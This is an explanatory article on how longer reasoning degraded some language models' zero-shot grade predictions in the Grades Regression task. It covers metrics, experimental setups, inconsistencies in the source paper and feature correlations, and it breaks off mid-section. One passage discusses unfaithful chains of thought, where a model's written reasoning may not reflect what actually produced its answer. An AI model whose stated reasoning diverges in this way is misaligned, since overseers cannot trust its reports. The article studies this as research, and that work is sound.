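# When longer reasoning moves a model's predictions from sensible priors to weakly predictive features

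## What is involved when a language model predicts a number about a person?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people use one to answer questions or to write prose and code, but a user can also give it a few facts about a person and ask it to estimate how well an applicant will do in a job, what a household earns, or what grade a student will get. Statisticians call the facts *features* and the quantity being estimated the *outcome*. Estimating a numerical outcome from features is called *regression*.

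*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of this sort, Grades Regression, built from a public dataset on students' habits. One record describes a male student who reports moderate stress and who, each day, studies for 6.2 hours, sleeps for 6.4, socializes for 1.5, and spends 0.9 on extracurricular activities and 9.0 on physical activity. The prompt, the text the model receives, consists of this record and a request to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. His actual grade was 7.3.

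Nobody could derive 7.3 from that student's record. It leaves out his ability, his choice of courses and how strictly his teachers grade, and another student with exactly the same habits might well have a 6.5. A well-posed mathematics problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it, so a wrong answer means a wrong step somewhere, and a patient reader can find that step. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) call a task realizable if the input determines the one correct label for each case, and unrealizable if the input leaves the outcome open. Most test sets for language models contain realizable tasks. Cruz and colleagues used US census surveys to create unrealizable ones, such as estimating the probability that a person earns more than $50,000, given the person's age, sex and other answers. They point out that more uncertainty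 remains when the model receives fewer features, and that even the best possible predictor would often have to give low-confidence answers.

When the outcome is a number, that uncertainty produces error that no method can remove. Suppose ten students have identical records and their grades average 7.0. Then 7.0 is the best single prediction for each of them, although it may be wrong for all ten. A model that predicts 7.0 for a student who earned a 7.3 may have done everything right, and a model that predicts 7.3 may have been lucky, so telling a good predictor from a bad one requires looking at errors over many students.

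Over many students, what counts is how the predictor weights the features. In the simplest form,

predicted grade = baseline + w₁ × study hours + w₂ × sleep hours + …

where each w is a number of grade points per hour. Take an invented rule that starts at 7 for a student who studies seven hours a day and moves by 0.3 points for each hour more or less. For the student above it gives 6.8. Now let the rule also subtract 0.2 points for every hour of physical activity beyond two. The answer drops to 5.4. Both rules are easy to defend in words, and the arithmetic is sound in both. They differ in a weight, and nothing in the record fixes that weight.

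### The prior

A statistician would get the weights by fitting the formula to data from a few hundred students with known grades. A language model that receives one record and no grades has to estimate the weights from what it learned in training. Researchers call a prompt with no solved examples zero-shot. A few-shot prompt includes some. In Grades Regression, these are 8 or 16 other students with their grades filled in, such as a woman who studies 9.4 hours a day, sleeps 5.2 hours and has a grade of 8.98.

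A model's prior is what it assumes about how features relate to the outcome before it sees any data from the task. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and revises it as data arrive. The prior matters little when there is plenty of data, but a model with a zero-shot prompt has no data from the task, so its prior determines the whole answer.

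A prior can be explicit. In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model gives a best guess for the weight of each feature in a linear formula like the one above, along with a standard deviation around that guess. For the students, a model might put study at 0.3 points per hour, give or take 0.1, and sleep at 0.1, give or take 0.2. The numbers for sleep would mean that it probably helps a little but possibly hurts. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) applies the same idea to other problems, including the strength of cement.

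A model that only answers the grade prompt writes no such table, so its prior has to be inferred indirectly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains of inferences, each building on the one before, so that the answers end up as samples from the prior. They applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) in settings where psychologists had already used it on people, including predicting everyday quantities. The model's priors resembled the human ones in broad shape. This gives some reason to expect a language model to start from roughly what a sensible person would assume about study and grades, though Zhu and Griffiths did not test that case.

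Such priors are informative. Cruz and colleagues ran 17 models zero-shot on their census tasks and found that the models ranked people well, tending to give higher scores to those with the outcome than to those without it. But the probabilities themselves were often badly off. If a model is calibrated, about 70 percent of the people it scores at 70 percent turn out to have the outcome. Most of these models were far from calibrated when they answered in multiple-choice form.

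The prior also has to supply the average grade. Cruz and colleagues told their models that the records came from US residents surveyed in 2018, because no single set of scores can suit every population. The zero-shot grade prompt doesn't specify a university, country or year. If students at some university average 7.5 and the model assumes an average of 6, its predictions will be about 1.5 points too low on average, even if it ranks the students well.

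### Two measures

Four invented students illustrate the two statistics that Gema and colleagues use. The table gives the students' habits and grades, along with three sets of forecasts. The first set uses the study rule above, 7 plus or minus 0.3 per hour of study. The second forecasts 7 for everybody. The third uses a naive sleep rule, which forecasts one grade point for each hour of sleep.

| Student | Study hours | Sleep hours | Actual grade | Study rule | Flat 7 | Sleep rule |
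|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Bruno | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 7 | 6 |
| Clara | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Duarte | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 7 | 7 |

The root mean square error, or RMSE, measures the typical size of a prediction error, so lower is better. It is the square root of the average squared error, where each error is the forecast minus the actual grade. The study rule has errors of 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. Their squares are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, giving an RMSE of 0.22. The flat forecast has an RMSE of 0.71. The sleep rule misses every student by a full point, so its RMSE is 1.0. For these four students, predicting from sleep is therefore less accurate than ignoring the records. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one miss by two points adds as much as four misses by one point.

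The Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The four students' study hours average 7, and lie −3, −1, 1 and 3 hours from that average. Their grades also average 7, and lie −1, 0, 0 and 1 points from it. Multiplying each student's two deviations and adding the products gives 3 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 6. The deviations in study hours have squares that sum to 20, and those in grades have squares that sum to 2. Dividing 6 by √(20 × 2), or about 6.3, gives a correlation of 0.95 between study and grades. For sleep and grades, the products are all zero, so the correlation is 0.

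Correlation measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with the real grades, so adding two points to every forecast of the study rule leaves its correlation at 0.95. RMSE also depends on whether the level and spread of the forecasts are right, so the same change raises it from 0.22 to 2.01.

Gema and colleagues score the predictions with RMSE and use correlation mainly as a diagnostic. They compute the correlation between each feature and the model's predicted grades, then compare it with the correlation between that feature and the real grades. In the invented class, sleep has a correlation of 1 with the sleep rule's forecasts and 0 with the real grades, and a gap that large shows that the rule puts weight on the wrong feature. A small gap does not necessarily indicate a mistake. Study hours have a correlation of 1 with the study rule's forecasts and only 0.95 with the real grades, because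 luck affects the grades but not the forecasts.

### What "spurious" means

Gema and colleagues describe their task as regression with spurious features. The word "spurious" is awkward because it covers at least three situations, and we would judge a forecaster quite differently in each.

A feature such as the last digit of a student's identification number may have nothing to do with the student's grades. If the two correlate in one class, that is chance, and the correlation is unlikely to recur in the next class. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label. But just before that, it explains spurious correlation as statisticians do, as correlation that does not imply causation.

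Under the statisticians' definition, the feature may predict very well. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Brightness does not raise the tide, but someone forecasting the tide from the brightness of the night might still do reasonably well. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that relying on a non-causal correlation can improve a model's predictions on new data of the same kind as the training data. If students who work hard are also more stressed, for example, a forecaster would be right to treat stress as a sign of good grades, even though stress does not cause them.

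In the student task, "spurious" mainly has a different sense. It refers to features that sound relevant but barely help predict the outcome in the data at hand. "Weakly predictive" is a clearer name for them because it makes no claim about causes. Sleep is a likely example. Many people have heard that tired students do badly, and that may be true in general, but among a particular set of students, hours of sleep may hardly separate the good grades from the poor ones. Gema and colleagues report that several of their inputs have little or no correlation with the grades. Whether a feature is weakly predictive depends on the dataset, and sleep might predict grades much better among students in an exam week.

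This reverses a familiar problem in machine learning. In the standard example, which Bell and Wang also discuss, an image classifier mistakes a cow on yellow ground for a camel because its training photographs show camels in deserts and cows in pastures. The background predicts well in those photographs even though it sounds irrelevant, whereas sleep sounds relevant to grades but predicts them badly. A person checking the predictions would notice the camel error at once but might well accept the reasoning about sleep. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that 36 percent appeal to relevance to the task to explain what makes a correlation spurious, while only 4 percent rely on causation. A weakly predictive feature like sleep passes a test of relevance because a sensible person would expect it to matter.

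### Longer reasoning and inverse scaling

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, and its length is usually measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Generating each token takes computation, so the number of reasoning tokens is a measure of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning the user requests. Gema and colleagues requested between 0 and 16,384 tokens from Anthropic's Claude models and from models with publicly available weights, and chose low, medium or high effort for OpenAI's o-series. Larger budgets produced longer traces, but the relationship was modest.

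There was good reason to expect longer reasoning to help. In algebra or programming, each line can hold an intermediate result for the next line to use, and a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. Gema and colleagues treat it as established that more test-time compute generally makes models more capable, sometimes more so than increasing model size. They also tested several sets of school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy did not fall as the reasoning got longer.

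A longer trace gives the model room to go through every feature of the student's record, recall what it has learned about each and check that the record makes sense. For instance, it might add up the hours for his five activities and find that they total exactly 24. But that total doesn't show how many grade points he loses for each hour of exercise. The model still depends on its prior for that, and longer reasoning can move it away from a good prior as easily as from a bad one.

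Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance falls as some resource grows. The term comes from studies of model size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) used a public contest to collect 11 datasets on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of those 11 tasks recovered once the models were large enough.

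Gema and colleagues apply the term "inverse scaling" to the length of a model's reasoning rather than its size, so in Grades Regression it means that RMSE rises as the traces get longer. This appears to be a separate phenomenon from inverse scaling with model size, because longer reasoning mostly maintained or improved accuracy when they gave reasoning models nine of the contest's tasks. On the student grades, however, several of their nine models became less accurate with longer reasoning when given a zero-shot prompt.

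## What did the student grades experiment do and find?

Grades Regression uses survey records from university students in Lisbon, covering the academic year from August 2023 to May 2024. The dataset appeared in April 2025 on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. Gema and colleagues used 500 of the students as test cases and drew examples at random from the rest. Each model predicted every test student's grade with no examples (zero-shot), with 8 examples, and with 16.

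The experiment tested nine reasoning models, all released in the first half of 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B from Alibaba; and R1 from DeepSeek. The last three have publicly available weights, so the researchers could run them on their own machines. R1 is by far the largest of these three, and they used a compressed copy that stores each weight in four bits. Compression can reduce accuracy, so the full R1 might have done slightly better.

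A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a prediction of 7.2 on one run and 6.9 on the next, with a reasoning trace twice as long. The researchers therefore asked each model every question several times. In one part of the experiment, they also used the differences in reasoning length that arose by chance.

### Three ways to vary the length

In the controlled setup, the researchers used the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, to tell the model to analyze the problem step by step. They also gave it a budget of, for instance, 4,096 tokens and added "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". Next to the budget they put a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", borrowed from the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They ran each budget three times per student, which gave 1,500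 zero-shot predictions per model at each budget.

To test a reasoning budget of zero, the researchers turned off thinking mode in the Claude models and used a different system prompt, which begins "Don't think." For the open-weight models, they started the reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They couldn't turn off reasoning in OpenAI's models, so the results for those models start at low effort.

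In the natural setup, the system prompt only asks the model to think step by step, with no budget, keyword or capitals, and the reasoning length varies by chance. The researchers collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning trace. The first point on the resulting graph averages the answers with the shortest trace for every student, the second point averages those with the second shortest, and so on.

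In the cautioned setup, the prompt again gives a token budget but adds, "You don't need to use all of your thinking budget before answering".

| Setup | What the prompt demands | What makes the length vary | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Use the whole budget | Budgets from 0 to 16,384 tokens, or low to high effort | 3 per budget |
| Natural | Think step by step | Chance | 5 per question |
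| Cautioned | Stay within a budget, with no need to use it up | Budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, or low to high effort | 3 per budget |

Hardly any user would write the controlled prompt, since a budget of 16,384 tokens is enough for roughly 12,000 words about a record with only seven features. However, researchers have to vary the length deliberately to measure its effect, and the prompt lets them do that, at least to some extent. The natural setup is much closer to how people use these models, but the researchers have to rely on whatever variation in length occurs by chance.

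### How the researchers measure length and error

Each point on the researchers' graphs shows an average length and an average error. They measure length by the tokens a model actually generated, because the models often used more or fewer than the budget. OpenAI reports this number for its own models, and the researchers could count the tokens for models they ran themselves. For Claude, they had only the text of the trace, so they estimated the number using an OpenAI model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

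Gema and colleagues call their error measure RMSE, but it is the mean absolute error. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they explain that they take the square root of the squared error for each question, which is just the size of that error, and then average the results. In the invented class of four students, forecasting 7 for everybody is off by one point for two students and exactly right for the other two. The RMSE of that forecast is 0.71, while its mean absolute error is 0.5.

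Mean absolute error is a reasonable measure, and the researchers apply it to every model and every reasoning budget, so it doesn't favour short or long reasoning. But it gives less weight than RMSE to rare, large misses. If long reasoning occasionally led a model to a very inaccurate prediction and otherwise changed little, the true RMSE would rise more than the graphs show. The researchers' numbers also shouldn't be compared with RMSEs from other studies.

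In the paper, a trend counts as inverse scaling if the error rises by more than 0.05 grade points and the confidence intervals do not overlap. A confidence interval is a range around an average that allows for chance variation in the sample. A trend counts as noisy if the error changes by more than 0.05 but the intervals overlap, and as flat if the error changes by less than 0.05.

Even a small increase in error can qualify as inverse scaling. On the 0 to 10 grade scale, an increase in average error from 0.70 to 0.76 would qualify if the intervals were narrow enough, though no student or teacher would notice the difference. The graphs for the Claude and OpenAI models cover errors from about 0.5 to 0.9 points, including the more accurate few-shot predictions, so longer reasoning can have increased these models' average error by a few tenths of a point at most. The graphs for the three models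 with public weights extend above one point.

Every record begins with the student's identification number, and in several cases R1 gave that number as the grade. The researchers capped each error at 1,000 to limit the effect of these mistakes, but one answer of "1308" among 1,500 predictions would still add 0.67 to the average error, more than ten times the threshold. It would also raise the uncertainty of the average by about the same amount, making the intervals so wide that they would almost certainly overlap. These mistakes therefore probably don't explain why R1 meets the strict criterion for inverse scaling in the controlled setup.

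### Results without examples

In the controlled setup, Gema and colleagues find that the zero-shot predictions of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini consistently get worse with longer reasoning. R1's predictions get worse over part of the range, while Qwen3-32B's improve. The other four models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3 and QwQ-32B, show no consistent trend.

Neither the company nor the generation of the model explains this division. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out on the same day, but only Opus 4 clearly deteriorates. OpenAI's o3-mini deteriorates, but its successor, o4-mini, does not. Alibaba's two models have the same number of parameters, yet Qwen3-32B improves while the other goes up and down. Qwen3-32B may have had more room to improve, since the graphs show larger errors for the models with public weights, but Gema and colleagues do not explore why it differs.

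The result is weaker in the natural setup, where the models aren't told to think longer. Only two of the nine models, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, clearly become less accurate as their traces get longer. The researchers classify Opus 4, Sonnet 4, R1 and both Alibaba models as noisy, and o3 and o4-mini as flat.

The paper reports results from the cautioned setup for the Claude and OpenAI models. All three Claude models still get worse with larger reasoning budgets, but Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lose less accuracy than when they are told to use every token. As in the controlled setup, o3-mini gets worse, o4-mini remains stable, and o3 declines somewhat.

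Gema and colleagues suggest that an optional budget keeps the Claude 4 models from exploring the features excessively. That is plausible, since a model that may stop early has less reason to look for more to consider. But the controlled setup also includes answers with thinking switched off, while the budgets listed for the cautioned setup start at 1,024 tokens. If much of the decline occurs between no thinking and a little thinking, the cautioned setup will show a smaller decline regardless of its prompt, because it leaves out that step. A fair test would compare the two prompts from 1,024 tokens upward, preferably at equal trace lengths.

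Adding examples to the prompt makes every model more accurate and removes the downward trend in all of them except o3-mini. This suggests that a poor zero-shot prior may not fully explain the trend in o3-mini.

### Conflicting descriptions of the same results

Gema and colleagues describe the zero-shot results inconsistently in several places. The table compares the descriptions in the main text with those in the appendix. "Worse" means that errors grow as the reasoning gets longer.

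| Model | Controlled, main text | Controlled, appendix | Natural, main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Noisy | Worse | Noisy |
| Claude Opus 4 | Worse | Worse | Noisy |
| o3-mini | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| o4-mini | Noisy | Marginally worse | Flat |
| o3 | Noisy | Marginally worse | Flat |
| Qwen3-32B | Better | Better | Noisy |
| QwQ-32B | Noisy | Noisy | Noisy |
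| DeepSeek R1 | Partly worse | Markedly worse | Noisy |

The researchers describe some of the results inconsistently, most clearly for Sonnet 4. In the appendix, they write that all Claude models get worse in the controlled setup, but their summary of the trends classifies Sonnet 4 as noisy. Under the main graph, they write that all models get worse. That graph shows only Opus 4, o3 and R1, so "all" may refer to these three, but the main text counts o3 among the models with noisy or flat trends. One sentence in the main text also lists o3-mini under both consistent and partial inverse scaling.

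The descriptions of the natural setup also differ. Under the main graph, Gema and colleagues write that Opus 4 gets worse, R1 improves, and o3 follows a weak U-shape, but in the summary of trends they describe Opus 4 and R1 as noisy and o3 as flat. In an appendix caption, they write that most models show inverse scaling in the natural setup, but in the main text they report two of nine. This caption repeats the one for the corresponding controlled graph almost word for word, so it may be a copying mistake.

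Gema and colleagues announced their findings in July 2025 and published a revised version of the paper that December in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. The conflicting passages are the same in both versions. The December version adds the explanation of how the researchers calculate errors and a paragraph on the wording of the prompts.

Most of the conflicts probably arise because the researchers sometimes describe the direction of a line and sometimes apply their rule. By definition, a noisy trend changes by more than 0.05 points. Sonnet 4's error may well have risen with longer reasoning, as they write in the appendix, but without the intervals separating as the rule requires. Someone applying the rule would then call the trend "noisy" even though the line on the graph falls. Where the two differ, the rule is the better guide because it accounts for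 chance.

The rule depends on the width of the error bars, which the paper also describes inconsistently. They are 95 percent confidence intervals according to the captions of the grade graphs, but standard errors according to the methods appendix. A standard error measures how far an average would typically stray if the researchers repeated the experiment with new students, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors to each side. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of an average over 1,500 predictions is 0.013. Two bars of one standard error would then separate once the averages differed by about 0.026 points, but two 95 percent intervals would need a difference of about 0.05. The label of a model near the boundary between "worse" and "noisy" could therefore depend on which bars the researchers used.

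Their calculation also treats the 1,500 predictions as independent, although they come from only 500 students. A student with an unusual grade produces three large errors instead of one. At the extreme, if the three predictions for each student were always identical, the correct standard error would be 1.7 times as large. Because the same students appear at every budget, the researchers could subtract each student's error at one budget from the same student's error at another, which would cancel out much of the variation between students. This paired comparison would show more reliably than overlapping error bars whether the errors of Sonnet 4 and o3 changed with budget.

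### Does the length cause the errors?

Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning causes worse predictions. But long traces and large errors might occur together because a model that becomes confused about a student repeats the same reasoning and then predicts badly. If so, cutting the traces short would not help, because the confusion would remain.

This objection does not apply to the controlled setup, because the researchers assigned the budget before the model wrote anything, so a confused answer that runs long does not move to a larger budget. Suppose that with a budget of 4,096 tokens a model writes 600 tokens about most students and 2,000 about a few confusing ones. The researchers average over all 500 students at that budget and compare the result with the average for the same 500 students at another budget, rather than comparing long answers with short ones. Both averages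 therefore include the confusing students.

Researchers running clinical trials similarly compare everyone given a drug with everyone given a placebo, whether or not they took all the pills, because patients who stop taking them may be sicker to begin with. In the grades experiment, a difference between budgets that chance cannot explain must come from the instruction.

The natural setup only partly answers the objection. Ranking the five answers for each student removes differences between students, since a difficult record contributes one answer to each rank, but it does not remove differences among the five answers. The model may happen to get stuck on a strange detail in one of them, such as a student exercising nine hours a day, and that answer may be both the longest and the worst.

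If this happened often, errors in the natural setup would grow with length in most models, even if length did no harm. But seven of the nine models have no clear trend. So there is little sign that confusion strongly links long traces to bad predictions in this task, although it could still contribute to the results for Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini.

The controlled setup rules out reverse causation, but it relies on an unusual instruction that the natural setup doesn't need. The natural setup leaves some room for reverse causation. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini get worse in both, so the evidence that longer reasoning causes larger errors is most convincing for them. Opus 4 clearly gets worse only in the controlled setup, so the case for it rests largely on results obtained with the instruction. The unclear natural result doesn't refute the effect in Opus 4, because five answers to an identical prompt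 probably differ much less in length than answers to budgets from 0 to 16,384 tokens, and a small difference in length would produce a small difference in error.

On the student grades task, four models show a clear effect when the prompt mentions the budget, but only two do when it doesn't. In the December version, Gema and colleagues argue that their findings are robust to the wording of the prompt because inverse scaling appears in all three setups. That claim is fair for the tasks as a whole but too strong for the student grades.

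### What changes along with the length

The controlled setup establishes that the instruction affects the predictions, but it may do so in ways other than by lengthening the reasoning. The keyword becomes more urgent as the budget grows, from "think" to "ultrathink". A person told to spend an afternoon on a question that seems to need a minute would suspect a catch, and a model trained on human writing might likewise treat the instruction as a sign that the obvious answer is wrong. It might then predict a lower grade for a student who sleeps too little, because the prompt implies that study hours cannot be the whole story.

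One printed example gives some support to this possibility. For the student whose habits add up to exactly 24 hours, Gema and colleagues show what Opus 4 wrote with a budget of 1,024 tokens and with a budget of 16,384. Both traces run to a few hundred words, and the second is no longer than the first. The two predictions differ by 1.7 points, and the one with the larger budget is much further from the real grade. Randomness alone could explain a single pair like this, but the example shows why the requested budget can't stand in for the actual length, and why a drop in accuracy between two budgets may not be caused by additional text.

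An experiment could separate the effect of reasoning length from the effect of the instruction's wording. Researchers could keep the prompt constant, cut off the reasoning at different points, and ask for a prediction each time, or they could compare traces of equal length that models wrote under different budgets. If the error depended on length in both cases, the wording would matter little.

For the Claude models, moving from no thinking to some thinking simultaneously turns on a thinking mode, replaces the system prompt and adds a reasoning trace. The new prompt includes an instruction to select from "the provided options", though the grade prediction task has none. Any of these changes could affect the answer. A rise in error between a budget of 0 and one of 1,024 tokens is therefore evidence about thinking versus not thinking, but only weak evidence about short versus long thinking.

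For Opus 4, this step accounts for most of the decline. The December version gives the correlation between its zero-shot predictions and the real grades at each budget. The correlation is 0.30 with thinking off, 0.20 at the smallest budget with thinking on, 0.15 at the next, and between 0.13 and 0.15 at all larger budgets. Correlation is not the same as error, but the pattern suggests that predictions don't keep getting worse as the budget grows. Opus 4 predicts best when it answers directly, does worse with a small reasoning budget and slightly worse with the next, and changes very little when the researchers request more tokens.

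The online demonstration by Gema and colleagues compares answers without thinking to answers with the maximum thinking budget, so it doesn't separate the effect of turning reasoning on from the effect of extending it. The distinction matters to someone deciding how to use a model. If turning reasoning on is what lowers accuracy, the remedy is to turn it off for this kind of estimate, because a smaller budget would recover only part of the lost accuracy.

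OpenAI's models avoid this difficulty because they always reason. Of the nine models, o3-mini provides the cleanest evidence on length because its errors grow from low to high effort, including in the natural and cautioned setups. But OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning traces, so the researchers can show that its predictions get worse but not that its reasoning moves from one feature to another.

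Answers given with thinking mode off may still contain reasoning. The model can write out an analysis in its visible reply, and the researchers count only the tokens in the reasoning trace. In a few-shot example that Gema and colleagues print, Opus 4 had a budget of zero, a system prompt telling it not to think, and a user prompt telling it to give only the answer. It still wrote more than a hundred words comparing the student with others before it gave a grade. On the graph, this counts as an answer with no reasoning. In the zero-shot example, the model gave only a number, as instructed.

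The researchers do not report how often such visible reasoning occurred. If it was common in the zero-shot condition, the comparison between thinking off and thinking on was partly between two kinds of reasoning, and the true difference between answering immediately and reasoning first could be larger or smaller than the graphs show. Counting all tokens before the final number, wherever they appear, would solve the problem.

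Finally, the experiment uses a single dataset. Repeating each question three or five times reduces the noise from the models' random choices, and 500 students are enough to estimate the average error in this survey quite precisely, but the results don't establish whether the same models would do worse on another survey. In Lisbon, study hours happen to be the best predictor of grades, so a model loses accuracy when its reasoning shifts to sleep and stress. The same shift might improve predictions in a survey where sleep predicts grades better.

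## What changes in the predictions as the model reasons longer?

A model's average error can grow because it starts to rank the students badly, or because it ranks them as well as before but predicts lower grades for everyone. To see which features the predictions follow, Gema and colleagues computed the feature correlations separately for each reasoning budget, using the zero-shot predictions from the controlled setup. This method uses only the records and the predictions, so it also works for OpenAI's models, whose reasoning traces outsiders can't read.

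The table gives the correlations that Gema and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4 in the December version of the paper. The first column of numbers is for the real grades, and the others are for the predictions at each budget.

| Feature | Real grades | 0 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
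| Stress | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Physical activity | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.53 | −0.54 | −0.52 |
| Sleep | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Study hours have the strongest correlation with the real grades. When Opus 4 answers without reasoning, its predictions also follow study hours more closely than any other feature in the table, though less closely than the real grades do. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, the predictions correlate more strongly with sleep and physical activity than with study hours. Measured by squared correlation, study hours account for 18 percent of the variation in the predictions without reasoning and 5 percent at the largest budget, while sleep rises from 9 percent to 32 percent. Sleep accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the real grades.

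Sleep therefore fits the description of a feature that sounds relevant but predicts little, while stress and physical activity fit it less well. Gema and colleagues write that the model shifts its attention towards sleep and stress, but the correlation between stress and the predictions stays weak at every budget. More stressed students get slightly higher predictions without reasoning and slightly lower ones with it. In this dataset, more stressed students have clearly better grades, so Opus 4 makes almost no use of a good predictor, and with reasoning the weak correlation has the wrong sign. Physical activity does correlate with lower grades, and the predictions reproduce that relationship almost exactly without reasoning but exaggerate it with reasoning.

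Gema and colleagues also write that the model's misattribution gets progressively worse as it reasons longer. But most of the change in the feature correlations, and in the correlation with the real grades, occurs between no thinking and a budget of 1,024 tokens. Over that step, the correlation with sleep rises by 0.23, out of a total rise of 0.27, and the correlation with study falls by 0.13, out of a total fall of 0.21. Beyond 2,048 tokens, no correlation in the table changes by more than 0.05.

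These correlations can differ from the weights the model gives each feature, because the features are related to each other. In every complete record that Gema and colleagues print, the hours for the five activities add up to 24, so a student who exercises more has less time for everything else. If a model ignored study hours and only subtracted points for exercise, its predictions would probably still correlate with study hours, since students who exercise less tend to have more time to study. Some of the remaining 0.22 correlation with study hours could arise this way, in which case Opus 4 gives study even less weight than the table suggests. Fitting a formula to the predictions with several features at once would estimate the weights better, but Gema and colleagues don't report one.

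They do report the correlations for other models, and conclude that these models also overemphasize sleep and stress. But the correlation between predicted and real grades, which summarizes how well a model ranks the students, changes differently across models as the reasoning budget grows. It falls in the Claude models. In OpenAI's o3 it follows a U shape and is already very low at the smallest budget. In DeepSeek's R1 it falls, rises, then falls again.

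The last two patterns are not easy to interpret. With only three effort levels, a U shape means that medium effort did worse than low and high. In R1's case, a single answer that gave the identification number as the grade would dominate the correlation, and Gema and colleagues describe a cap only for the errors. The evidence that more reasoning moves predictions away from study hours and towards sleep is therefore much stronger for Claude than for o3 or R1.

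### One student, three predictions

Student 471 in the test set studies for 6.2 hours a day, sleeps for 6.4 and exercises for 9.0. His real grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384.

In both reasoning traces, the model goes through all seven features. It counts the study time in the student's favour, notes that his 6.4 hours of sleep is less than the recommended 7 to 9, treats his moderate stress as not a serious problem, and sets his gender aside. It then adds up the hours and describes his amount of exercise as extremely high. From this, it speculates that he may be an athlete whose intensive training exhausts him and who sleeps too little to recover.

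With the smaller budget, the model writes that nine hours of exercise a day is more than a full-time job and concludes that the student's grades are probably "slightly above average but not excellent". With the larger budget, it considers that the figure might be a data entry error but takes it at face value. It then calls the exercise the main barrier to his academic success, predicts a grade between 4 and 5, and answers 5.

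The two traces contain nearly the same facts and the same story, and differ mainly in the size of the penalty for exhaustion. If we take 7.2 as the starting point, the penalty is half a point in one trace and 2.2 points in the other. The model doesn't calculate the penalty in either trace. It never estimates how much an hour of exercise lowers the grade, or compares that with the benefit of 6.2 hours of study. The model may also be counting the same problem twice, because it treats short sleep and heavy exercise as separate concerns and then as a harmful combination. If both lower grades only by making the student tired, the penalties overlap.

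This is an extreme case. The prediction of 5 is off by 2.3 points, while Opus 4's average errors on the graph stay below one point, so most students' predictions can't have moved this far. It is also a better example of overreaction than of reliance on an uninformative feature, because students in this dataset who exercise more do tend to have lower grades.

We also can't be sure that the story of exhaustion produced the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how reasoning models work internally, lists unfaithful chains of thought among the known failures. In these, the model's written reasoning diverges from its internal computation. For example, Opus 4 might have arrived at a low grade because of the instruction's urgent wording and written a story to match. Researchers could test this by deleting the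 passage about exercise from the trace and letting the model finish from there. If it still answered 5, the passage would not have been the cause.

The correlations don't have this weakness, because they measure what the model predicted for 500 students, whatever it wrote about them. They also fit the story in this case. Across the test set, predictions with reasoning are higher for students who sleep more and lower for students who exercise more, as we would expect from a model that penalizes exhaustion.

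### How a shift in weights becomes a larger error

The correlations show which features the predictions follow, but error also depends on the level and spread of the predictions. A standard identity separates the three. Let p be a student's predicted grade and g the real one. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors:

mean squared error = (mean of p − mean of g)² + variance of (p − g)

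Write SDₚ and SD𝑔 for the standard deviations of the predictions and the real grades, and r for the correlation between them. The variance of the errors is then

SDₚ² + SD𝑔² − 2 × r × SDₚ × SD𝑔

Adding and subtracting r² × SD𝑔² turns this expression into two terms that can't be negative, so that

mean squared error = (difference of means)² + (SDₚ − r × SD𝑔)² + (1 − r²) × SD𝑔²

and the RMSE is the square root of the total. The first term measures whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. The second measures whether they have the right spread, and it disappears when the predictions vary r times as much as the grades do. A forecaster with weak information should therefore keep the predictions close together. The third term is the error that would remain after someone had corrected the level and the spread.

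The following numbers are invented. In both columns, the real grades have a standard deviation of 0.75.

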